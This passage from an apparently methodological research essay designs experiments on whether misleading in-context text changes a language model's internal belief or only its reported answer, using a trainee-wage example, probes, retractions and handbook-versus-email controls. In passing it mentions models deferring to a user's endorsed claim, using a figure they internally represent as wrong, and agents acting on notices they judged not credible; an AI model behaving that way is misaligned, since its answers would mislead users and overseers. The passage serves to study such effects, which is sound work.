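| Report bias | Near 89% | False | $4.25 | $170 |
| Belief change, original available | Near 89% | True | $4.25 | $206 |
| Report bias, original blocked | Near 50% | False | $4.25 or $5.85 | No consistent total |
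| Belief change, original blocked | Near 50% | True | $4.25 or $5.85 | $206 |

The retraction column assumes that the model takes the retraction seriously and that any blocking continues while the false sentence is in the context. The table leaves out the direct true/false question about $5.15 because a deferential model might answer "true" in every row.

Suppose model A, which scored 83%, goes back to $4.25 after the retraction, so it can still reach the original figure. When it sees only the false sentence, its probe scores $5.15 as true, even with all the controls, and the model gives $206 as the weekly pay. Pushing the claim towards "false" makes the model give both $5.15 and $206 less often. Belief change without loss is then the best explanation, although a role that governs the answer, the probe and the calculation would produce the same results.

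Real results will often be less clear. If the probe scored $5.15 as true but the model calculated $170, the probe might be tracking the expected answer. The intervention would help test this. If it changed the direct answer but not the weekly pay, the direction would be influencing what the model reports rather than the figure it uses in the calculation.

If the probe scored $5.15 as false and the model still calculated $206, the model would be using a figure it represents as wrong. The agents that acted on notices they had rated as not credible may have done something similar. Running the task with a different user who never endorsed $5.15 would show whether the model was going along with the first user.

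The direct answer and the calculation can also recover separately. After Tian and Rizoiu trained misled models on the true capitals, the models gave the right answers again, but the decisions that depended on those answers did not recover. A retraction in the context may work differently, but a researcher who repeats only the direct question after it could miss a lasting effect on the calculation.

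### When the original is in an earlier passage

The second version of the test puts the original answer in the context. A handbook for an invented company gives the trainee wage on 1 January as $4.25, and a later email gives the wage on the same date as $5.15. The model can't have learned the answer in training, so without either document it should give each of the three amounts about a third of the probability. The control has the handbook and an email that doesn't mention the wage. All three amounts can now rotate between roles, as the items did in 1985. The researcher deletes only the email to check that the original answer returns.

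Both documents must refer to the same date, because otherwise the email could reflect a pay rise and the model would be right to follow it. Chattaraj and Raj (2026) studied legitimate updates of this kind in 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. They gave each of 46 categories a value, replaced it repeatedly, and asked for either the first value or the latest. Models recalled the first value 96% of the time when each category had received 50 values, and 25% of the time when each had received 300.

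A single false email is therefore unlikely to stop the model from retrieving the handbook's figure in a short context. If the model answers $5.15, it has more likely favored the email's figure than lost access to the handbook's. Asking the model separately what the handbook said and what the wage was would help confirm this. Later text normally leaves earlier activations intact, so the failures after hundreds of updates are better understood as failures of access, although Chattaraj and Raj describe them as though the first value had been overwritten.

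The models' errors also show a weakness in the modified test. When models failed to recall the first value, they mostly gave no value or another from the same category, and fewer than 1% of the errors were values that had never appeared. A model can reject $5.85 just because that figure isn't in the text, without knowing that the handbook gives $4.25 as the trainee wage. Tversky and Tuchin made a similar objection about people who could rule out a can of Sunkist.

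The remedy is to list $5.85 in the handbook as the wage for a different job. The model must then remember which amount belongs to trainees, not just which amounts it has seen. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, show that this is harder. Their models read facts that placed people in locations, then judged those facts and new combinations of the same people and locations. As each person and location appeared in more facts, the models still recognised nearly all the facts they had read, but wrongly accepted more of the new combinations. These errors occurred without any misleading information, so the control condition needs the same extra wage.

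Running both versions on the same model would show whether false text affects recall from the weights and retrieval from the context differently. If the modified choice fell to 50% for Nebraska but stayed near its baseline for the company, the false text would be interfering with recall but not with retrieval. An operator could then expect a trusted document in the context to help. If the modified choice fell in both versions, adding the right document might not be enough, and the operator would have to remove the false one.
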